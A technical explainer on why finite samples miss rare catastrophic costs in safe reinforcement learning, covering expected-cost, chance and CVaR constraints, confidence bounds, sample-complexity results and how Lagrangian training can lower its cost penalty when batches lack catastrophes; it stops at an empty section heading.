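# Estimating rare catastrophic costs from finite samples in safe reinforcement learning

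## Cost constraints and the samples that stand in for them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or control software, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second quantity, cost, which represents harm such as a collision, an overload or a damaged machine. The agent must still earn reward while keeping some measure of its cost below a limit. Researchers cannot observe this measure directly, so they estimate it from a finite number of runs. A disaster that happens once in ten thousand runs will usually not appear in a sample of a thousand.

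### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the agent's action. Each step yields a reward and a cost, and the designer sets a cost limit, $d$. In an example from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the agent drives a remote-controlled race car to a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. The cost is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, and the limit of 15 allows light contact with the tyres but not a hard crash.

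A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions, and training consists of changing it. An episode is one complete run of the policy, from a starting state to an end. The episode cost is the sum of the costs of its steps,

$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. (Many papers also give later steps less weight, which makes no difference to the argument here.) The same policy can produce a cheap episode and then an expensive one, because the starting state varies, the environment has its own randomness and some policies choose partly at random. A policy therefore has a whole distribution of episode costs. A constraint reduces that distribution to a single number, and the choice of number decides which policies count as safe.

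### Three constraints and their estimators

The most common choice is the average. An expected-cost constraint requires

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven ways of writing a safety constraint and count a limit on expected cost among the most popular. Its appeal is largely mathematical, because expected cost adds up over steps just as expected reward does. An algorithm can therefore combine the two into one quantity, reward minus a multiplier times cost, and raise the multiplier whenever the cost exceeds the limit. If the designer knows the transition probabilities, the problem becomes a linear program, as Lu and Yi point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026). But an average doesn't show how costs vary between episodes. Eckel,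 Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that expected-cost constraints treat rare severe events as equivalent to frequent mild ones.

An expectation is also an average over every episode that the policy could produce, which means infinitely many. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix on their definition of safety: the constraint concerns the true expectation, and their experiments estimate it by averaging over finitely many separate evaluation episodes. With $N$ episodes whose costs are $C_1, \dots, C_N$, the estimate is

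$$\hat{J}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i.$$

They add that even the exact constraint would not keep every single episode below the limit.

A chance constraint limits a probability instead. For a cost level $\ell$, often the cost limit itself, and a permitted probability $\delta$, it requires

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C > \ell) \le \delta.$$

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement of the same kind for an automated warehouse vehicle, which must, with at least a set probability, reach its loading dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery as it can. Chance constraints are harder to handle than averages because the probability that a total exceeds its limit does not split into a sum over steps. Lu and Yi address this by tracking how much of the cost limit remains, so that the probability of exceeding the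 limit follows a step-by-step recursion.

The simplest estimator for a chance constraint is the share of sampled episodes whose cost exceeds $\ell$. An equivalent check sorts the sampled costs and compares the one at the $1-\delta$ position with $\ell$. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the second method, which requires no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

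The third constraint uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average cost over the worst $1-\alpha$ share of episodes, so CVaR at level 0.99 averages the worst 1%. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, use the standard definition

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\}$$

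and require the result to stay below the limit. The best value of $\nu$ turns out to be the value at risk, the cost that marks off the worst $1-\alpha$ share. The second term then adds the average amount by which episodes in that share exceed it.

To estimate CVaR, researchers sort the sampled costs and average the top $(1-\alpha)N$ of them. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, run each policy for 100 episodes and average the ten costliest, which estimates CVaR at level 0.9. During training, the policy-gradient method of Chow and colleagues replaces the expectations in its update rule with averages over $N$ sampled episodes, and Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use the CVaR of recent episode costs to set how heavily the algorithm penalises cost. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*,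 point out that only the worst $(1-\alpha)N$ samples effectively enter the average, so the variance becomes large when $1-\alpha$ is small.

### A policy with a rare catastrophe

Suppose a policy's ordinary episodes cost 10 on average and never more than 20. Each episode also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a catastrophe, which adds 1,000,000 to its cost. The cost limit is 25, as in all of Tetteh and Fleming's tasks.

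The true expected cost is

$$10 + \frac{1}{10{,}000}\times 1{,}000{,}000 = 110,$$

more than four times the limit. Now let someone evaluate the policy on 1,000 episodes. The probability that none of them contains the catastrophe is $(1 - 1/10{,}000)^{1000}$, or about 0.905. In roughly nine evaluations out of ten, then, the average comes out near 10 and the policy passes comfortably. The tenth evaluation is not accurate either, since a single catastrophe among 1,000 episodes lifts the average to about 1,010. No sample of this size can give a figure near 110. The estimator is unbiased, in the sense that its results would average out to 110 over many repeated evaluations, but that is little comfort to someone who runs one.

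A chance constraint that permits a 1% probability of costs above 25 gives a different result. Ordinary episodes never exceed 20, so only the catastrophe can exceed 25. Its probability is 0.01%, so the policy satisfies the constraint. The sample usually gives an estimate of zero, and a sample with one catastrophe gives 0.1%. Both estimates lead to the correct verdict. This would remain true if the catastrophe were a thousand times more damaging because, as Chow and colleagues observe of value at risk, such a measure does not account for the size of costs beyond its threshold.

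CVaR at level 0.99 does account for catastrophes. They make up one hundredth of the worst 1% of episodes, so they contribute $0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000$ to the average cost of those episodes, and ordinary costs add at most 20. The true value is therefore about 10,000, or 400 times the limit. The estimate from 1,000 episodes is the average of the ten highest costs. It is at most 20 if the sample contains no catastrophe and about 100,000, ten times the true value, if it contains one.

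| Constraint | Limit | True value | Estimate from 1,000 episodes without a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 25 | 110 | about 10 |
| Probability of a cost above 25 | 1% | 0.01% | 0% |
| CVaR at level 0.99 | 25 | about 10,000 | at most 20 |

The policy passes all three tests on the sample. On the true values it passes only the chance constraint.

### Blind constraints and blind estimates

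The constraints can fail to prevent the catastrophe for two reasons. A policy can satisfy the chance constraint exactly and still cause the catastrophe at the same rate, so a million more episodes would only confirm that the policy satisfies it. The expected-cost and CVaR constraints do rule the policy out, but the policy can appear to satisfy them when they are estimated from a sample that contains no catastrophe. Rewriting the constraint doesn't solve this second problem, because the catastrophe would still be missing from the sample.

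Either fault can affect any of the three constraints, depending on the numbers. If the catastrophe adds 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, the true expected cost falls to 20, and the policy satisfies the expected-cost constraint even though the catastrophe can still happen. If the damage stays at 1,000,000 but the chance constraint tightens from 1% to 1 in 100,000, the policy violates it tenfold, yet 1,000 episodes still contain no violation about 90% of the time. The fault is then in the estimate rather than the constraint. The strictest version, which Wachi and colleagues include, must hold with probability one. This policy violates it, but the same 1,000 ordinary episodes would be consistent with perfect compliance.

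Some methods deliberately ignore part of a cost's magnitude. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each episode's cost by the limit and caps the result at 1, on the reasoning that the size of the excess is secondary once an episode has broken the limit. The cap keeps extreme values from destabilising the calculations, but it also gives the same score to an episode that costs 26 and one that costs 1,000,010. In the running example, the average capped cost is 0.40006 with the catastrophe and 0.4 without it. A designer who uses the method can still require breaches to be rarer, but not smaller.

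Much of the recent literature criticizes limits on average cost. Chemingui and colleagues object that such a limit lets a policy offset rare disasters with many safe runs. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy whose cost is 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but its CVaR at level 0.9 is 100. They also tested standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, where the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on average. The average hid the tail most clearly for constrained policy optimization, a widely used algorithm, whose cost on one task averaged 19 across all episodes and 139 in the worst tenth.

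Those measurements are a good reason to look beyond the mean, but they concern bad episodes common enough to appear in a sample of 100. The catastrophe in the running example would be missing from 99% of such samples. Switching from the mean to CVaR would not reveal it and would make the error larger. A sample without the catastrophe understates the expected cost by a factor of about 11, and CVaR at level 0.99 by a factor of at least 500. A constraint that puts more weight on the worst episodes depends more on the episodes that a small sample is likely to lack. No average of observed costs can exceed the largest cost in the sample, so estimating a larger one requires some assumption about the shape of the tail.

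Many algorithms train a critic, a model that predicts future cost from the current state and action, and use its predictions in place of raw averages. The critic has the same problem because it also learns from episodes. *BCPPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for limiting tail risk, notes that some of these predictions are based on little data because the events are rare.

Published evaluations tend to be small compared with the example. Eckel and colleagues average each trained policy's results over 100 episodes, as do Tetteh and Fleming. In one comparison of their own method's variants, Vignola and colleagues compute cost violations from five evaluation episodes at each stage of training, which would miss a 1-in-10,000 event 99.95% of the time. Their theoretical guarantee rests on assumptions about the system's dynamics, so the small sample does not undermine it, and five episodes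 may be plenty for a task whose costs vary little. But the averages alone could not distinguish a policy that never causes a catastrophe from one that causes it once in 10,000 episodes.

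## What a finite sample can show about a rare cost

A run of episodes without a catastrophe is still evidence about a policy, and a short calculation gives its strength. Suppose each episode contains a catastrophe with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ episodes contain none is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

After a clean run, the evaluator can ask which values of $p$ would have made such a run unlikely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

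$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true probability were higher than this, a clean run of that length would occur less than 5% of the time, so $3/n$ serves as a 95% upper bound on $p$. It is the zero-failure case of the exact binomial bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, extend the corresponding test from simple failure counts to any quantity that cannot be negative.

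A thousand clean episodes therefore show that the catastrophe happens in fewer than 0.3% of episodes. The true rate in the running example is 0.01%, so the bound is correct but thirty times the true rate. The 100-episode evaluations by Tetteh and Fleming would give a bound of 3%, and five clean episodes would give 45%. The bound on $p$ also bounds the average cost. If a catastrophe costs 1,000,000, a rate of 0.3% adds 3,000 to the average, so 1,000 clean episodes with an average cost of 10 show only that the expected cost is below about 3,010, not that it is below the cost limit of 25.

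This assumes that the test episodes are independent and come from the conditions in which the policy will operate. It also assumes a single policy, fixed before the evaluation, because someone who tests many policies and keeps one that had no catastrophes needs a stricter bound.

The textbook confidence interval, the sample average plus or minus about two standard errors, fails here. Ordinary costs lie between 0 and 20, so a sample of 1,000 without a catastrophe has a standard error of at most 0.32 and an interval no wider than about 10 ± 0.6. The true value is 110. The nominal 95% interval therefore misses it in at least nine evaluations out of ten, because the evaluator estimates the standard error from the same sample that lacks the catastrophe. The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the observed data, so it also cannot account for a catastrophe missing from the sample. Zhu and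 Duchi note that both methods are valid at most in the limit of ever larger samples.

### Measuring the rate

It takes far more data to estimate $p$ than to put a ceiling on it. Plain sampling estimates $p$ by the share of episodes that contain a catastrophe. This estimate has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing its standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

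A sample of $n$ episodes, each with probability $p$ of catastrophe, contains $np$ catastrophes on average. The precision of the estimated rate depends almost entirely on how many catastrophes the evaluator sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 catastrophes. If one episode in 10,000 is catastrophic, that takes about a million episodes, and with 1,000 episodes the relative error is 316%. An event ten times rarer would need ten million episodes for a 10% error.

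The expected cost is almost as hard to estimate, since catastrophes account for 100 of its 110 units. The standard deviation of a single episode's cost is about 10,000, so the average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of 316, nearly three times the expected cost. Reducing the standard error to 11, or 10% of the expected cost, takes about 830,000 episodes.

### Showing that the average is within the limit

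An evaluator may not need the exact value, only assurance that it is at most 25. Suppose a different policy has the same ordinary costs, averaging 10, and the evaluator knows that the only other possible event is a catastrophe costing 1,000,000. The policy meets the limit if

$$10 + 1{,}000{,}000\,p \le 25,$$

that is, if $p$ is at most 1.5 in 100,000. By the $3/n$ rule, about 200,000 clean episodes establish this with 95% confidence. The original policy would almost never pass, because 200,000 of its episodes would contain 20 catastrophes on average. But the test also turns away many acceptable policies. One with a catastrophe rate of 1 in 100,000 has an expected cost of 20, within the limit, yet it gets through 200,000 episodes without a catastrophe only 14% of the time.

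Hoeffding's inequality requires much less knowledge. It applies to independent costs between 0 and some known maximum $b$, whatever their distribution, and guarantees with 95% confidence that

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le \hat{J}_C + b\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses the two-sided version, which has a slightly larger logarithm. If $b$ is about 1,000,000 and the sample average is 10, the last term must shrink to 15, which takes about 6.7 billion episodes, more than 30,000 times the earlier figure.

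The difference comes from the ratio of the largest cost to the available margin, here about 67,000. The first method needs three times this many episodes, while Hoeffding's inequality needs one and a half times the square of the ratio. The inequality has to hold for every cost distribution in the range, including that of a policy whose cost is zero in half its episodes and a million in the other half. The sample average for such a policy fluctuates far more than it does when catastrophes are rare. Knowing the form of the catastrophe rules such policies out. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, describe Hoeffding's inequality as valid but weak, and propose a tighter interval that still requires a known finite range.

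Much of the gap arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose, though, and a clean run can close most of it even if the evaluator doesn't know what form the catastrophe would take. Before looking at the data, the evaluator splits each cost into the part up to 20 and any excess above 20. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average of the first part tightly because that part has a range of only 20. The excess is at most about 1,000,000, and if no sampled cost exceeds 20, the clean-run calculation limits how often an excess can occur. Dividing the 5% error allowance equally between the two parts gives a requirement of about 250,000 episodes. Doubling the maximum cost still doubles this requirement.

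### Costs with no known maximum

Without a maximum, no number of episodes is enough. Take any policy and alter it so that, with a tiny probability $\eta$, an episode incurs an extra cost of $B/\eta$. The expected cost rises by exactly

$$\eta \times \frac{B}{\eta} = B,$$

however small $\eta$ is. The probability that $n$ episodes reveal the change is at most $n\eta$. For a sample of a million episodes and $\eta$ of one in a trillion, it is one in a million. The evaluator would see the same data from both policies, although the second could have an expected cost higher by 100 or by a billion. A procedure that gives a valid upper bound for every policy must therefore allow for every value of $B$, so at least 95% of the time its upper bound is infinite.

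Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the general result for any family of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members also belongs to the family. For such a family, a confidence set that contains the true mean with 95% probability for every member must also contain any other number with at least 95% probability. Similarly, a test rejects a false hypothesis about the mean no more often than it rejects a true one. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, points out that the theorem also covers sequential sampling, so using the data to choose when to stop does not help.

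Costs are usually non-negative, which violates the second condition because non-negative costs cannot have a mean of −5. This removes only half of the problem. The proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues treats larger and smaller means separately, and its argument for larger means requires only that costs have no upper limit. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) contains a construction that works directly for non-negative values. Suppose a cost is zero except with a small probability, chosen so that all $n$ samples are zero 90% of the time. For $n = 1{,}000$ this probability is about 1 in 9,500, so a rare cost of about 9,500 times $m$ gives any desired mean $m$.

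A lower bound on the mean is still possible, as Zhu and Duchi explain, because costs cannot fall below zero to cancel out a large one. One of the tests they study divides each cost by the limit, giving $x_i = C_i/d$, and computes

$$\min_{0\le t\le 1}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+t(x_i-1)}.$$

A value below 0.05 is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the expected cost is within the limit. In the running example, a sample of 1,000 episodes with a single catastrophe gives about 0.04. The value is low because a policy whose average cost is at most 25 can incur a cost of a million in at most 25 of every million episodes, so even one is unlikely in a sample of 1,000. Samples alone can thus show that a policy exceeds its limit, but not that it stays within it.

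The evaluator therefore needs an assumption from outside the sample, but it need not be a maximum cost. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) derives intervals for unbounded quantities from a known bound on the variance or on a moment of order slightly above 1, and uses the 1956 theorem to show that some such bound is necessary. An evaluator who knew that the standard deviation was at most 10,000 would need about 9 million episodes using Chebyshev's inequality. But the evaluator cannot get the bound from the sample, because the altered policy above produces the same data even though its variance is higher by about $B^2/\eta$.

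| What the evaluator knows | Method | Episodes needed to show an average of at most 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Size and form of the catastrophe | $3/n$ rule | 200,000, all clean |
| Maximum cost of about 1,000,000 | Splitting costs at 20 | 250,000, all at or below 20 |
| Standard deviation of at most 10,000 | Chebyshev's inequality | 9 million |
| Maximum cost of about 1,000,000 | Hoeffding's inequality | 6.7 billion |
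| No maximum and no moment bound | None | No number is enough |

*All rows assume that the observed average is 10.*

In many simulators, the maximum cost of an episode can be calculated from the largest cost per step and the episode's length. A designer can sometimes create a maximum by capping the cost that the system can incur. Chance constraints don't require a maximum, because they depend only on whether an episode exceeds the cost level. Showing that costs above 25 occur in at most 1% of episodes takes 299 episodes with no cost above 25, and lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. However, chance constraints ignore how far a cost exceeds the level, which is why the running example passed one.

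### The error of a CVaR estimate

At level 0.99, only ten of 1,000 episodes enter the CVaR estimate. How much this hurts is easiest to see when the cost is either 0 or 1 and the probability $p$ of a 1 is less than $1-\alpha$. CVaR is then $p/(1-\alpha)$. If $p$ is half of $1-\alpha$, its estimate has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2n(1-\alpha)}}.$$

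No unbiased estimator does better in this case, because the number of 1s contains all the sample's information about $p$. Estimating CVaR at level 0.99 takes roughly a hundred times as many episodes as estimating the mean of a comparable cost.

General bounds come close to this rate. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves that for costs between 0 and 1 the error is at most of order $1/((1-\alpha)\sqrt{n})$, ignoring logarithms. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, improve this to $1/\sqrt{n(1-\alpha)}$, which at level 0.99 reduces the required sample a hundredfold. Their bound also tightens when the estimated CVaR is small, as it is after a clean run, but it includes a term of order $1/(n(1-\alpha))$ that does not shrink with the estimate. In the running example, with a single fixed policy and 1,000 clean episodes,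 this term is more than three times the largest possible cost, so the bound gives no information.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) states a similar limit. When the tail share $1-\alpha$ is no larger than the allowance for error in the estimated distribution, the upper bound on CVaR is the maximum possible cost. The standard allowance for sampling error, $\sqrt{\ln(20)/(2n)}$, is 3.9% for a sample of 1,000 episodes. An evaluator would need about 15,000 episodes for this kind of bound on the worst 1% to fall below the maximum.

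The definition of CVaR shows how demanding the constraint becomes. Setting $\nu = 20$ in the formula from the previous section gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.99}(C) \le 20 + \frac{1{,}000{,}000\,p}{0.01}.$$

This guarantees a value below 25 only if $p$ is at most 5 in 100 million. Showing that $p is that low takes 60 million episodes without a catastrophe, compared with 200,000 for the average. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the general rule that a change in the cost distribution can move CVaR by up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the distance between the old and new distributions. A hidden catastrophe that adds 100 to the mean can therefore add 10,000 to CVaR at level 0.99, as it does in the running example.

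Other results assume light tails instead of a maximum cost. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) requires costs to be sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, meaning the probability of a large cost falls at least as fast as under a normal or an exponential distribution. The running example satisfies this assumption, as every bounded cost does, but its scale parameter is in the hundreds of thousands. Someone who chose a scale of 10 after seeing a sample with no catastrophes would get a narrow interval around the wrong number.

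### Learning a policy that keeps the constraint

So far the policy was given, but an algorithm that has to find one needs enough data to compare many policies. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) studies how many samples this takes under an expected-cost constraint, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. The algorithm has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later steps, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the effective length of an episode. The algorithm must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable reward.

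If the policy may also exceed its cost limit by $\varepsilon$, the number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

the same as without any constraint. If the policy must respect the limit exactly, the number rises to

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the Slater constant, which is the cost limit $d$ minus the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves. The guarantee holds with high probability over the samples.

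The Slater constant $\zeta$ enters because the algorithm must allow for errors in its cost estimates. It trains against a slightly stricter limit, so that a policy that meets that limit on estimated costs also meets the real one. The stricter limit reduces the reward, and when $\zeta$ is small, even a slight tightening can exclude most of the good policies. To keep the lost reward below $\varepsilon$, the tightening can be only of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$, and the algorithm must estimate costs to that precision. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the precision, so $\zeta^2$ appears in the denominator. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, which means that for some problems no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples.

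Two papers from 2025 extend the result. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, Wei, Li and Yang (2025) replace discounted totals with long-run averages and again find that exact compliance multiplies the required number of samples by $1/\zeta^2$. Their matching lower bound covers algorithms that sample every state and action equally often, and their upper bound assumes a condition on the variance of future rewards and costs. In *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025) allow $m$ constraints at once. Their upper bound grows in proportion to $m$ when small violations are acceptable and to $m^3$ when they are not.

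Recorded data add a difficulty because the algorithm cannot choose what to sample. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, show that an algorithm needs more records the more rarely they contain the states and actions that the best policy uses. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee zero violation from such data unless some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit.

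All these theorems scale the cost of a step to a fixed range, from 0 to 1 in most of them and from −1 to 1 in the work on recorded data. This scaling matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. If the worst step costs 1,000,000, dividing by that figure turns the cost limit of 25 into 0.000025. Suppose the safest policy has an expected cost of 10. Its margin of 15 becomes a Slater constant of 0.000015, and $1/\zeta^2$ is about 4.4 billion. In a comparable task whose worst step cost 1, the Slater constant would be 15, so the catastrophe multiplies the bound by $10^{12}$. A bound that doesn't mention rare events can therefore still be very large because $\zeta$ is small. These are worst-case figures, and a particular problem may be much easier.

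Sample bounds for CVaR objectives depend more explicitly on rarity. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, analyse an objective that applies CVaR at every step instead of once to the episode total. With a tail share $\tau = 1-\alpha$, their lower bound on the number of samples grows as $1/\tau$ and their upper bound as $1/\tau^2$, so exactly how many samples a very small tail share requires remains an open question. In the extreme case where only the worst reachable outcome counts, they show that the requirement is of order $SA/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. As in the clean-run calculation, the algorithm has to see an outcome to learn that it is possible, and an outcome of probability $p$ takes about $1/p$ attempts to appear.

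### Reliability testing and prior evidence

The same problem arises in testing life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software, such as flight control, whose failure rate must be around one in a billion per hour. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating such a rate takes three billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years on one system. They concluded that statistical testing cannot quantify reliability at this level, and that redundant software versions do not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently is just as hard.

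Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a vehicle does no worse requires about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Simulated episodes are much easier to collect than road miles, and 200,000 of them may be feasible, but the resulting bound applies to failures in the simulator, which may lack the conditions that cause failures on the road.

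A Bayesian can object that testers already have some evidence about $p$ from design, physics or earlier systems. This evidence can go into a prior, a probability distribution over $p$ before testing, which the test results then update. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) took this approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* and found that testing adds little if the prior is vague. For example, if every value of $p$ is equally likely initially, then after $n$ clean episodes the probability that the next $n$ are also clean is only about one half.

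A more informative prior does reduce the burden. Suppose the evaluator believes with probability $\theta$ that the catastrophe is impossible, and makes no assumption about $p$ otherwise. The least favourable way to distribute the remaining belief is to place it just above the highest acceptable rate, $p_0$. After $n$ clean episodes, the probability that $p$ exceeds $p_0$ is then at most

$$\frac{(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}{\theta+(1-\theta)(1-p_0)^n}.$$

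With $p_0$ at 1.5 in 100,000, as in the running example, a prior belief of 90% reduces the requirement for 95% confidence from 200,000 clean episodes to about 50,000. A prior belief of 50% barely reduces it. With a prior belief of 95%, the evaluator needs no episodes at all, because the prior already meets the required confidence. The evaluator then has to justify the prior. A proof that the policy cannot reach certain states could support a high value of $\theta$, provided the model behind the proof is accurate. A good record from earlier policies is weaker support, since further training may have changed the behaviour that produced it.

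For an expected-cost constraint, the prior must also cover the size of a catastrophe. Unless the evaluator thinks that size and probability are linked, even a million clean episodes would not change beliefs about the size. If those beliefs give so much weight to enormous losses that the average size is infinite, the expected cost stays infinite however long the clean run. The prior must therefore set a maximum cost, or at least have a tail light enough to make the average finite, and clean episodes cannot test that assumption.

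## How training against sampled constraints hides rare costs

The $3/n$ bound applies to a policy that stays fixed throughout the test. During training, the algorithm uses sampled costs to update the policy after every batch of episodes, so a catastrophe missing from a batch affects the next policy as well as the current estimate.

### One Lagrangian update

The multiplier that weighs cost against reward is a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, and most safe reinforcement learning methods, according to *SGPC* (2026), use one. The algorithm maximises

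$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where $J_R$ is the policy's expected reward and $J_C$ its expected cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation, which can also fall when the policy is safely below the limit.

An update begins with a batch of $N$ episodes under the current policy. The algorithm averages their costs to get $\hat{J}_C$ and then adjusts the multiplier. *Learning When to Act* (2026) uses a typical rule,

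$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda + \eta(\hat{J}_C - d),\ 0,\ \lambda_{\max}\big),$$

in which $\eta$ is a step size and the clip keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a maximum. Finally the algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i - \lambda C_i)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $R_i$ and $C_i$ are the reward and cost of episode $i$. Actions from episodes with high reward and low cost become more likely. Practical versions usually replace the episode totals with critics' predictions of how much better or worse than average each action is.

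In the running example, ordinary episodes cost 10 on average and one in 10,000 contains a catastrophe costing 1,000,000. Suppose the batch size is 100, the step size is 0.01, and the multiplier starts at 1 with a maximum of 10. About 99% of batches contain no catastrophe. Their average cost is near 10, which is 15 below the limit of 25, so the multiplier falls by 0.15. After seven such updates it reaches zero and the algorithm maximises reward alone. The true expected cost is 110 throughout, and updates based on that value would have raised the multiplier by 0.85 each time.

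A batch with one catastrophe has an average cost of about 10,010, which would raise the multiplier by almost 100 if there were no maximum. Ninety-nine decreases of 0.15 and one such increase average +0.85, so the rule is right on average even though it moves the multiplier the wrong way in 99 updates out of 100. With the maximum, the multiplier stops at 10 and returns to zero after 67 clean batches. The chance that the next 67 batches are all clean is about 51%.

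Until a batch contains a catastrophe, a high multiplier does little to prevent one. It scales only the ordinary costs in the batch, so the update reduces the policy's costs in ordinary episodes. This lowers the risk of catastrophe only if the same behaviour causes both ordinary and catastrophic costs.

In the batch with the catastrophe, one episode accounts for 99.9% of the total cost, and the update makes every action in that episode less likely, including the many that had nothing to do with the catastrophe. To keep such extreme updates from destabilising training, many implementations rescale the batch to a standard deviation of 1. The catastrophic episode then lies about ten standard deviations above the average whether the catastrophe costs a million or a billion, so the update no longer reflects the size of the loss.

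Bigger batches would help, but collecting them can slow learning. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this trade-off for an algorithm that normally updates its policy at every step. Updating the multiplier just as often leaves only one sample per estimate, while freezing the policy until a large batch is ready makes learning much slower. Frequent updates on a large store of older episodes, many of them from earlier policies, made the multiplier overshoot. In the running example, a batch would need 10,000 episodes to contain one catastrophe on average.

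Even when costs are frequent, the multiplier lags behind the policy because it accumulates past excesses. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed cost and multiplier oscillating a quarter of a cycle apart, with many of the intermediate policies in violation. They damped the oscillations by adding terms that respond to the current excess and its rate of change. *SGPC* still describes severe oscillations in primal-dual methods, especially near the boundary of the safe set. The added terms depend on measured cost, so they can't respond to a catastrophe that has not occurred. After a catastrophe does occur, the term for the current excess drops to zero at the first batch without one.

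*Learning When to Act* reports that policies can get much worse during such training in simulated control tasks where the policy chooses how long to wait between control signals. On an inverted pendulum, the Lagrangian method's best saved policy had a violation rate of 7.95%, while its final policies averaged 43.49%, with large differences between training runs. On a second task, the best saved policy had almost no violations, but episodes under the final policy often ended early, which the averaged constraint signal did not capture. These failures were common, so collecting more samples would not have fixed them. The gap between the best and final policies also shows that safety depends heavily on which policy a developer keeps.

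### Selecting policies by their estimated cost

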